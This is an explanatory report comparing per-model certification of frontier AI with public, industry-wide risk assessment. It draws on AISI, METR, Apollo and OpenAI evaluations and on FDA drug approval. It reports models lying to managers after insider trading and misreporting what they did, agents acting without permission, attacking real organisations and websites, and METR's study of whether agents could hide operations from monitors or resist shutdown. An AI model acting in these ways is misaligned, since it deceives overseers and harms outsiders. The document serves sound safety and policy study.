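# Should AI safety evaluations certify individual models or inform the public about overall danger?

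## What AI safety evaluations measure and the two uses proposed for them

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers, government institutes and independent groups run these tests, mostly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Some of the people involved want evaluators to judge whether a particular model is fit for release, much as a drug regulator judges a drug. Others want evaluators to tell the public and governments how dangerous AI development as a whole has become.

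A frontier model has no single purpose to test it against. The same model may draft a contract, repair software and explain a laboratory protocol, and many now also work as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Evaluators therefore have to choose which models to test and for which dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, was the first state body to do this. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI looked for models likely to match or surpass the best available. It used the computing power spent on training a model as a rough guide, knowing that this could miss other risky systems.

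### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Capability tests come in several forms, which differ mainly in effort and realism. In the form that takes the least effort, evaluators ask a model hundreds of questions and have a second model grade the answers against an expert's rubric. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) reported that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Agent tests give the model a longer task, such as a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it has to find an item that the testers have hidden in a computer system. Human uplift studies take the most time, because evaluators have to compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

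CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of a model's output from tests of what people can do with that output. The two can give very different results. In a study CSET cites on planning biological attacks, participants' expertise affected their success more than access to a language model did. That study dates from January 2024, when models were far weaker than they are now.

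Behaviour tests examine what a model does when it has a choice. The evaluation group Apollo Research built an early example for the UK government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Its researchers put a language model in charge of a fictional firm's share portfolio, made clear that insider trading is illegal, sent it messages about looming bankruptcy and then gave it an inside tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied to its manager afterwards. As AISI cautioned when it described the demonstration, one staged case does not show how often a model would do this in real use.

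Test results depend heavily on the situation the testers build. OpenAI tested its model GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same month, AISI reported on simulations of supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder tampers with software that others will install. GPT-6 Astra engaged in such attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be right, and a reader who saw only one would get a poor idea of how the model behaves.

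Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitors that a developer uses to keep people from misusing a model's abilities. Evaluators test safeguards by trying to bypass them. Before the 2023 summit, AISI and the company Faculty AI bypassed one model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, and their more elaborate attacks took a couple of hours. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists such "jailbreaks" significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

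Evaluators often switch off some of these protections for capability tests to find out what the model could do for someone who had bypassed or removed them. This practice is also hazardous. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents with open internet access took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

Any capability score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Computing power alone can change the score. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated cyberattacks in spring 2026, it allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and performance was still rising at that limit. A low score may therefore reflect too little effort by the testers. Testers can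 also inflate a score by tuning their prompts on the tasks they later score, so AISI tunes prompts on one set of tasks and scores the model on another.

### One test, from task to conclusion

AISI's hardest cyber test so far, Zero Energy, shows how evaluators use a task to reach a judgement. It is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into and take over step by step. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for the model to find. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the range from 10 to 13 November 2026.

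The model took over the network in all 12 runs. Its median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The conditions favoured the attacker. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) stresses that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the publicly available product. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

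The result of twelve out of twelve covers one model on one network, which is not enough to support a conclusion about danger. AISI took the results as support for OpenAI's own view that both models reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI had already put GPT-6 Astra at that level in September. It defines a model at this level as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone guiding each step. OpenAI requires safeguards for such models against malicious users and against unauthorised action by the model.

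A risk model links a score to a rating like this by explaining how a given ability would lead to harm. AISI wrote in 2024 that without detailed risk models it could not turn evaluation results into assessments of risk. It hoped eventually to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold.

A model can also get a perfect score on one set of tests and still fail harder ones. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware that the company sorted by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

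### Who runs the tests, and on what terms

Developers test their own models first and publish some of the results in a system card, a document released with the model. Government institutes run separate tests. The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

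AISI cannot block a release. It describes itself as a secondary check, not a regulator, and leaves release decisions to the companies. American testing also depends on companies' consent. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The administration then did not publish the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

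METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the independent group that comes up most often in this dispute. It left the Alignment Research Center in 2023 to become a separate nonprofit, and it studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free tokens they provide.

Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test a closed model, and the developer sets terms. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI supplied the final version and a "railfree" one, and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning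 it writes out before answering. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about its findings.

Evaluators also have limited time. In 2024, AISI planned to begin with automated tests, which take one to two weeks including the write-up, and to investigate further only where the results raised concern. A full investigation with expert testers could take several weeks.

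### Certifying a model and informing the public

Certification is an assessor's judgement that a specific item meets a standard and is fit for a stated use. An aggregate risk assessment is a periodic judgement of the danger a whole industry or field poses, whichever model that danger comes from. Evaluators can use the same tests for both, but the two processes differ in almost every other way.

| | Certifying a model | Informing the public about overall danger |
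|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | One model, with the safeguards its developer plans to ship | The whole field, including models that companies use only internally |
| Question asked | Is this model fit for this release? | How dangerous has AI development become, and how fast is that changing? |
| Output | A pass, a refusal or a list of conditions | A published assessment with its evidence and uncertainties |
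| Audience | The developer, a regulator, and customers who rely on the verdict | Citizens, legislators and governments |
| Timing | Before release, and again after a major change | At regular intervals, whatever the release calendar |
| Consequence | The model goes out, waits or gets stronger safeguards | Nothing automatic; people may change laws, budgets or their own precautions |

The conclusions can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. A developer asks an institute to test a finished model called Heron before launch. With its safeguards off, Heron breaks into a simulated company network in eight runs out of ten. Six months earlier, the best model from any developer succeeded in one run out of ten. With the safeguards on, skilled testers fail to get Heron's help with an attack after two weeks of trying.

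A certifier could write, "Heron, with these safeguards, meets the standard for release through the developer's own service." That verdict would rest mainly on the testers' two unsuccessful weeks. It would no longer hold if the developer published Heron's parameters, because users could then remove the safeguards. Someone writing for the public would start from the eight successful runs and might write, "AI models can now break into company networks like this one unaided, and half a year ago they rarely could." Heron's safeguards hardly affect that statement, because rival developers will probably build similar models and Heron's own developer can run a copy with no safeguards.

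The two judgements can even move in opposite directions. Suppose Heron only matches six models already on sale. A certifier might pass it easily, because its marginal risk (the danger it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible) is small. Yet the overall danger may have grown over the same half-year, as the number of such models in circulation rose from one to seven.

Of the evaluation results used to inform the public, trend figures differ most from a verdict on a single product. AISI rates its cyber tasks by how long human experts would need to complete them, then tracks the length of task that successive models can complete. In May 2026 it reported that this length had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. The trend combines tests of individual models to describe how capabilities change from one model to the next.

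Informing the public depends more on who sees the results than certification does. A certifier can keep its evidence confidential if its verdict is public and people trust it, but a warning seen only by a company or a ministry doesn't inform the public. Much of what evaluators learn reaches only companies or governments. AISI keeps the details of its methods secret so that nobody can game the tests, and it publishes only a selection of its results. In its first industry-wide assessment, METR wrote a private report for each of the four developers before it wrote a public one. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), those companies could redact non-public information about themselves but had no right to approve the public version.

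An institution can pursue both uses with one set of tests, and AISI already does something close to this. The UK government set up the institute to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, which fits the informing use. The institute said in 2024 that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that the science was too young for certification. But it wanted decision-makers to use its findings when judging whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. In its post on Zero Energy, AISI reported on two named models and also described a rapid advance in cyber capability since April.

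The disagreement is therefore over what evaluators should aim at when staff, time and access are scarce, and over what readers may infer from the results. An evaluator who wants to certify a model will spend the available time on the version about to be released and its safeguards. One who wants to gauge the overall danger will want to test the company's strongest model, whether or not the company plans to sell it. Readers go well beyond what the testers examined if they conclude that AI development is under control because one model passed its tests, or that a particular model should stay off the market because AI in general is growing more dangerous.

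## The case for approving each model before release

People who want evaluators to certify AI models often compare them to medicines. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the evidence and approved the drug. Scholars and research institutes have proposed that a regulator similarly examine each frontier model before release, with the power to refuse it. Much of their argument depends on how the steps of drug approval work together.

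### A drug's route to the American market

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, asked what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. According to the report, the agency has about 18,000 staff and a budget of about $8 billion, around half of which comes from fees on the companies it oversees.

A company with a promising drug first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must register it with the FDA as an Investigational New Drug and submit its trial plan, which an ethics board reviews. The company and the FDA agree in advance on the endpoints, the outcomes that will count for or against the drug, so the company cannot pick a flattering measure after the trial.

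Human trials usually have three phases. In Phase I, researchers look for a safe dose by testing the drug on fewer than 100 people over several months. In Phase II, up to several hundred patients with the disease take the drug for up to two years while researchers study whether it works and what side effects it has. Phase III involves up to 3,000 volunteers and lasts one to four years. A trial of that size can reveal adverse reactions too rare to appear among a few dozen people.

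According to *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), the FDA monitors these trials on roughly the same schedule as the company. The company then files a new drug application, a very large file of trial results and manufacturing data. Specialist staff review it and may inspect the company's records and sites. The FDA sometimes also consults an advisory committee, which can include patients, academics, consumer organisations and industry. The FDA then either approves the drug or declines and asks for more evidence.

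The decision also covers the label. The company proposes the wording, which has to include information from the required trials, and the FDA reviews it with the rest of the application.

The agency keeps some power over a drug after sales begin. It often requires further studies, called Phase IV trials, and it collects reports of "adverse events", harms that appear among people taking the drug. It can inspect factories, ask for new warnings or take the drug off the market.

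Medical software follows a variant of this route that is a closer match for AI, because software keeps changing after release. A developer can include a plan for expected updates in its application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those updates without applying again, though a new use needs a new approval.

### Why required tests and the power to refuse work together

Carpenter and Ezell call this kind of system approval regulation. By their definition, a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the data to decide whether the firm may proceed. Many rules contain only part of this. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required AI developers to report certain test results to the government, but they did not need permission based on those results.

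A regulator is in a weak position unless it can both require tests and refuse approval. If it could only require tests, a company could run a poor one, report the result and release the product anyway. A regulator that could refuse approval but not require tests would have to decide on whatever evidence the company chose to send. With both powers, it can also set rules for how companies test, and companies have a strong reason to follow them because an application based on the wrong test will be rejected.

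The power to refuse also makes companies test more than they otherwise would, since a regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company does. To use invented numbers, suppose a company thinks its new product has a 50% chance of being safe, and each clean trial triples the odds in favour of safety. One clean trial brings the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, which is enough for the company to launch. The regulator requires 95%. A second clean trial brings the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, and a third to 27 to 1, or just over 96%. The company therefore runs three trials instead of one, and any fault that shows up only in the second or third is found before launch. According to Carpenter and Ezell, most of the cost of approval comes from these experiments rather than from the agency's own decision.

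Companies also have a reason to behave well between applications. Drug makers earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable firm depends on future approvals. A good reputation with the regulator can improve its chances of approval and shorten the wait.

This incentive might be even stronger in AI, where products follow each other much faster. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and it was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). A company on that schedule would need approval again within weeks, so it would have a lot to lose by misleading its regulator. But the regulator would also have only weeks to learn about each product, while the FDA has years.

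### What approval would change for AI developers

Supporters of approval usually argue first that the burden of proof should fall on the developer, who knows the model best and profits from selling it. Currently, outside evaluators look for evidence that a model is dangerous, and people tend to treat the model as safe if the evaluators find none, even though they may just have run out of time. Under approval regulation, the developer would have to show that the model is safe enough, and missing evidence would count against release.

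Putting the burden of proof on companies also changes what they tell the government. A former chief counsel of the FDA told the Ada Lovelace Institute that because the burden falls on industry, "there is interest in educating the FDA about the technology". This could matter a good deal for AI, because developers know far more about their models than any ministry does.

An AI regulator could weigh a model's risks against its benefits for a stated use, as the FDA does with drugs, if the tests were good enough to support the comparison. The FDA approves some drugs with severe risks because their benefits are high. Sceptics argue that a strict burden of proof would amount to a ban, because nobody knows what a proof of safety for a frontier model would look like, but the FDA's approach does not require that kind of proof.

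Requiring approval would also give somebody the authority to block a release. AISI, as a secondary check, can only share its findings. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). But a company can refuse a request, and is most likely to when a delay would cost it the most money.

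A legal standard would apply to rivals too. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company made a related argument in late 2026, saying that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to competitors and that its own pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage. It proposed limiting how far AI systems may exceed human abilities through a series of thresholds, each of which a developer could cross only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI wanted the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it did not say where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

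Companies might respond to a strict regulator by moving to a laxer country. The history of drug regulation offers some reassurance. European countries long had easier approval standards than the United States, but Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe then moved towards the American approach, and that many observers now consider Europe stricter. However, Carpenter and Ezell think common rules would matter far more for AI than for medicines, because harm from a model can spread across borders so easily.

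The last part of the case is about timing, because American law began requiring approval of new drugs only after people had died. Under the 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act, federal officials could inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but could not keep a new drug off the market. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent its maker had not tested, killed more than 100 people. Congress required review before sale the following year. In the 1960s the FDA refused to approve thalidomide, a drug for pregnant women that caused deformities in 20,000 children worldwide, and a 1962 law made companies provide substantial evidence that their drugs work.

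The Ada Lovelace Institute wants governments to act on AI before a disaster of that kind, partly because a regulator can order pills off the shelves, but nobody can collect the copies of a model once its developer has published the parameters.

### Proposals for an AI equivalent

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an FDA-like body for algorithms in 2016. The idea reached Congress in 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus testified in favour of "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI that evaluates large-scale deployment". He said the review would balance risks and benefits. Under this wording, a model that only a few researchers use would presumably not need review. The wording does not specify what evidence a developer would have to provide.

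Other proposals would intervene at different points. Carpenter and Ezell list licensing plans from Microsoft, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, and the campaign groups Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, among others. These and similar plans would variously require a licence to develop a model, deploy one or run a large datacentre. An early licence covers dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a model's parameters, but the regulator would have less evidence because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

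The Ada Lovelace Institute developed a fuller version from a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. It borrowed the FDA's idea of an "approval gate", a point in development that a product can pass only with sufficient evidence. The institute thinks a gate works best once a risk can be identified but before it can spread. For general-purpose models, it placed the gate before they go on the market. The table compares its main recommendations with the closest steps for a drug.

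| Step for a drug | Nearest step in the institute's plan for AI |
|---|---|
| Registration before human trials | Developers notify the regulator of large training runs and share information about them |
| Trials | Developers evaluate capabilities, assess risks and document their data; third parties audit the model, possibly with a controlled trial in real-world conditions |
| Dossier and decision | The regulator approves or refuses the model before sale; sector agencies also approve certain uses |
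| Label | Companies that build on a model tell users which model it is and what alternatives they have |
| Adverse-event reports | Developers and the companies that build on their models disclose incidents, including near misses; an ombudsman may take complaints |
| Withdrawal | Developers, companies that build on their models and hosting services must restrict, suspend or retire a model that proves harmful |

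The plan includes separate approval of uses because a general-purpose model, unlike a drug, has no single stated purpose. Some of its risks appear only when a hospital or a bank uses it, so the institute would leave those risks to the agencies that already oversee such fields.

The regulator proposed by the institute would also have strong powers to investigate developers and make them produce evidence, and the law would protect whistleblowers. The regulator would need a large budget to use these powers. For comparison, the institute cites the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, with revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, with around £90 million and 700 staff. It thinks an EU agency for AI would need far more, and that large developers might pay part of the cost.

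Carpenter and Ezell are more cautious and think AI may not yet have the conditions for effective approval. They suggest that regulators could learn what they need to know from lighter rules, such as registration and reporting. Drug regulation developed this way over most of a century. They concede that learning by experience has a serious drawback if the worst harms come first.

The developer OpenAI made some of the most detailed proposals of 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, which set out guidelines for the stage before release. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.) Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence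 about an activity's risk, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

A safety case would serve roughly the same purpose as a drug dossier, but the people judging it would be executives of the company that wants to finish the training run. Under the rules described in IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

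OpenAI has also called for a larger but limited government role. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists stronger public institutions to conduct pre-deployment evaluations among the company's aims, but does not list a power to refuse release.

### Licensed private certifiers

A government could also license private bodies to certify models. The FDA already does this on a small scale with medical devices. Accredited outside reviewers help it review medium-risk devices, and the agency reviews the riskiest ones itself.

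Under a state veto, officials decide whether each model can be released and answer for it to ministers, courts and voters. Under private certification, officials choose who may certify, and they can set the certifiers' standards, inspect their work and withdraw their licences, but they do not examine each model. If a certifier passes a model it should have refused, the government may find out only after release.

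The effect of a private certifier's refusal depends on the law. If developers need a certificate to sell a model, a refusal stops the release as a state veto would, at least until another certifier approves the model. If certificates are voluntary, a developer can release the model without one, though it might face wary customers or more expensive insurance.

Private bodies could probably hire specialists faster than a ministry can and pay them closer to what AI companies offer. Several of them could also try different tests. But a developer that chooses and pays its own certifier can look for a lenient one. This is easier when standards are vague, as they are for frontier models, because a lenient certifier can defend almost any verdict.

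The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded from research on auditing in other industries that self-assessments and audits by contractors the company hires are consistently worse than audits by accredited third parties or governments. It therefore wants outside auditors to support the regulator, which would still see the safety evidence itself. It also wants the industry to pay mandatory fees to the regulator, which could then hire the auditors. Auditors paid this way would have less reason to please the developer.

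### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can also apply a standard to their own models. On 28 September 2026, the day it published its guidelines on safety cases, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported the decision in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* and called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

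The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools and services even where this might be unsafe. In a statement in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), Jain connected the problem to the model's strengths, saying that it had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

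NPR reported a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI would not release the model. The company moved on to a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the decision.

The episode supports the case for approval because it shows that a per-model standard can be definite enough to hold up a release. Researchers tested a particular model, found particular faults and stopped a valuable product before it reached customers. OpenAI was already testing for such faults. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on deceiving users, obeying restrictions and behaviour in realistic work environments, and includes external evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research. The card is the closest thing GPT-6 Astra has to the dossier a drug company submits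 for approval, but no regulator had to accept it.

The episode is much weaker evidence about regulation, because OpenAI was judging itself. It set the standard, decided that the model had not met it, and bore the consequences. If its executives had decided to launch anyway, no outside body would have had the authority to overrule them based on those tests. The decision also did not bind OpenAI's competitors.

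The timing makes it even harder to generalise. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. A company under that much scrutiny may hold itself to a stricter standard than it otherwise would.

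Jain's account also compared the model with its predecessor. That is a sensible way to notice that something has got worse, but a new model could pass by matching an unsafe predecessor. A regulator would need a standard that did not depend on the company's earlier releases.

The decision concerned release to customers, and the model already existed inside the company. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions a separate alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff begin to use it. A regulator that reviewed only releases would leave this earlier decision entirely to the company.

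### Drug regulation in practice

Drug regulation has weaknesses too, especially after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study by Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had committed to 85 further studies of those drugs. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of the commitments (31%) and submitted another 8 for the agency to review. They had done neither for the other 51 (60%). Some of these studies may have needed more than five years, but this is still a poor record for a system that relies on later studies to catch what the trials missed.

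These figures are consistent with Carpenter and Ezell's account of incentives. Before approval, a company finishes its trials because it cannot sell the drug without them. Once the drug is on sale, the company earns the same money whether or not it finishes the next study. The FDA can still withdraw the drug, but it is unlikely to take a useful medicine away from patients because a study was late. An AI regulator would face the same problem with a model that thousands of businesses relied on. It might keep more of its leverage by granting approvals that expire unless the developer completes the promised tests.

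The evidence gathered before approval has weaknesses too. In some areas of medicine, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for what patients care about. A cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink, because waiting to see whether patients live longer would take years. AI evaluators also depend on stand-ins, such as a simulated network in place of a real one. Medical researchers can at least check later whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, if somebody completes the follow-up studies.

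Approval shortcuts can gradually weaken a standard. The FDA clears some medical devices because they resemble one it has already approved. Reviews of this route have found "predicate creep", in which small changes between generations add up until the newest device is far from the use the agency originally approved. AI developers who release a new version every few weeks would have good reason to ask for a similar route.

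The FDA has had trouble staying independent of the companies it regulates, partly because so much of the expertise is in industry. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that around a quarter of the agency's advisory committee members had conflicts of interest over a five-year period. The rules bar such members from taking part, but the FDA regularly grants waivers because it needs their knowledge. McKinsey advised the agency on opioid policy while drug companies were paying the consultancy to help them sell opioids. Independent advice would be at least as hard for a regulator to get in frontier AI, where a few developers employ many of the leading experts.

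Approval is also expensive. A multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which favours large companies, and patients wait for the drug while the trial runs.

The FDA can demand trial results, patient data and in some cases internal emails, but after approving a product it releases only a summary of safety and efficacy to the public. That may be enough for a patient deciding whether to take a particular drug, but the public would learn little about the AI field as a whole from similar summaries of approved models.

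## The case for telling the public how dangerous AI development has become

METR states its purpose on its website: "We inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems." It still tests individual models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which it evaluated before their release in 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. But it thinks tests tied to a release come too late for some of the worst dangers, and since 2025 it has been developing regular assessments of the AI industry as a whole.

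### Dangers that come before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a short METR essay from January 2025, makes the core argument that a company can put outsiders at risk with a powerful model it has never sold, simply by keeping a copy or using it at work. Crash tests for cars, choking-hazard checks for toys and clinical trials for drugs come in time if they are done before sale, because these products mainly endanger the people who use them. METR agrees that testing before sale would also make sense for AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass adoption.

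Theft is one way this could happen. A test before release does little to prevent it, because thieves can take the parameters as soon as the model exists. METR points out that training is harder to undo than release or internal use. A company can withdraw a model from customers and tell staff to stop using it, but an intruder can still steal it.

A company's employees could also misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and METR doubts that society wants a few people deciding in secret how to use very powerful systems. The model itself could also act against its developers' intentions. An agent working inside the company might sabotage later AI research, copy itself to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it. METR thinks this could happen even during training, long before a tester examines the finished model.

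Governments already require people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology to take strong security measures well before anyone deploys the results. METR wants similar rules for developers of AI that could automate AI research or help someone build advanced bioweapons.

METR also argues that a developer who builds a model in secret and announces it only at launch has exposed the public, without its consent, to a risk that nobody outside the company knew about. People also lose the chance to prepare. METR gives the example of an image generator with its safeguards removed, which can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who don't know that such a tool exists may believe a shocking photograph they would otherwise have suspected was fake.

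METR says that testing models before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and is probably necessary for responsible development. But it thinks other measures get too little attention. It wants developers to forecast what their next models will be able to do, and to test for dangerous capabilities at least before many employees start using a model. It also asks for better security and monitoring inside companies, disclosure of dangerous capabilities even in unreleased models, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. An approval regime could include several of these measures, especially if the regulator had to approve training runs as well as releases.

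Beth Barnes, who founded METR, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the ideal time for a check is before a company commits to a large training run. The company can then estimate how far its best existing model is from each danger threshold and ask whether the necessary protections will be ready in time. Once it has spent heavily on a new model, its staff will find it hard not to use that model.

Barnes also argued, calling it "a bit of a hot take", that delaying a release could do harm. Outside experts can study a released model and warn the public about its dangers, and the developer can then withdraw it, unless it has published the parameters. If the model stays inside the company during a long review, the company may build a stronger one while outsiders know less and less about its models. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra spared customers the model's faults but left independent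 researchers without a public version to study. A regulator could answer part of Barnes's objection by publishing what it learned during a review, though drug regulators usually publish only a summary.

METR's argument gained some support in 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Apollo Research wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The incident is good evidence that an unreleased system can harm outsiders. It does not show that a public assessment would have prevented the attack, and Apollo itself recommended placing evaluators inside the companies.

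### Assessing the whole industry

In the autumn of 2025, METR set out a programme based on this argument. It said in its *Progress Report* (2025) that it would regularly judge whether the leading AI companies, taken "in aggregate", create a significant danger of loss of control in the near term. It planned to assess each company periodically, without focusing on any one model, and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The idea grew out of its evaluation of GPT-5, in which METR considered the risk from that model and from others that might soon follow.

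Combining the results matters because small risks add up. In an invented example, four companies each run an independent 2% risk of a serious loss-of-control accident in a given year. The chance that all four avoid an accident is 0.98⁴, or about 92.2%, which leaves a 7.8% chance of at least one. A certifier that allowed each company a risk of up to 2% would pass all four, even though the public would face almost four times that risk.

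METR ran a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how their staff used AI agents. METR then asked what those agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether an attempt could succeed despite the companies' safeguards.

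METR judged ability using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. In one challenge, agents tried to hack METR's infrastructure, and in another they had to work out how to mimic sunlight. METR also looked at what agents had achieved in real work and what they had notably failed to achieve.

METR collected incidents of bad behaviour from system cards, private company reports and its own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations, which are easier to run but may not reflect how agents act in ordinary work. To study safeguards, it asked the companies about their monitoring and tested how much the models depended on written reasoning that a monitor can read. One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses in its monitoring systems.

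METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR says its broad access let it conclude this without the caveats its earlier assessments needed. It now considers assessing companies periodically much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing one model at its public launch.

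The process was less open than the published result might suggest. One of its organisers described it in a blog post, *total research transparency would be nice*. METR had to decide in advance what argument about risk it wanted to make, then send the companies questions clearly connected to it. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in something other than human language, and all four companies said they did not use such designs, but it could not ask them to describe their training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss the material. A friend of the organiser compared the exercise to a security audit in which the auditor gets no blueprints and has to ask whether anyone knows of an unlocked door.

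A questionnaire of this kind works well only for dangers the evaluators already have in mind. The pilot also covered only four large American companies, so it could not measure the risk from Chinese developers or smaller firms. METR should be able to afford further rounds, because in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, partly for risk assessments.

### Task time horizons

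METR also publishes a measure of AI progress that needs much less cooperation from companies. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the task time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

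METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group calculates a model's time horizon. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, though for a few tasks it uses estimates instead. It then gives the model six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and checks the results for cheating.

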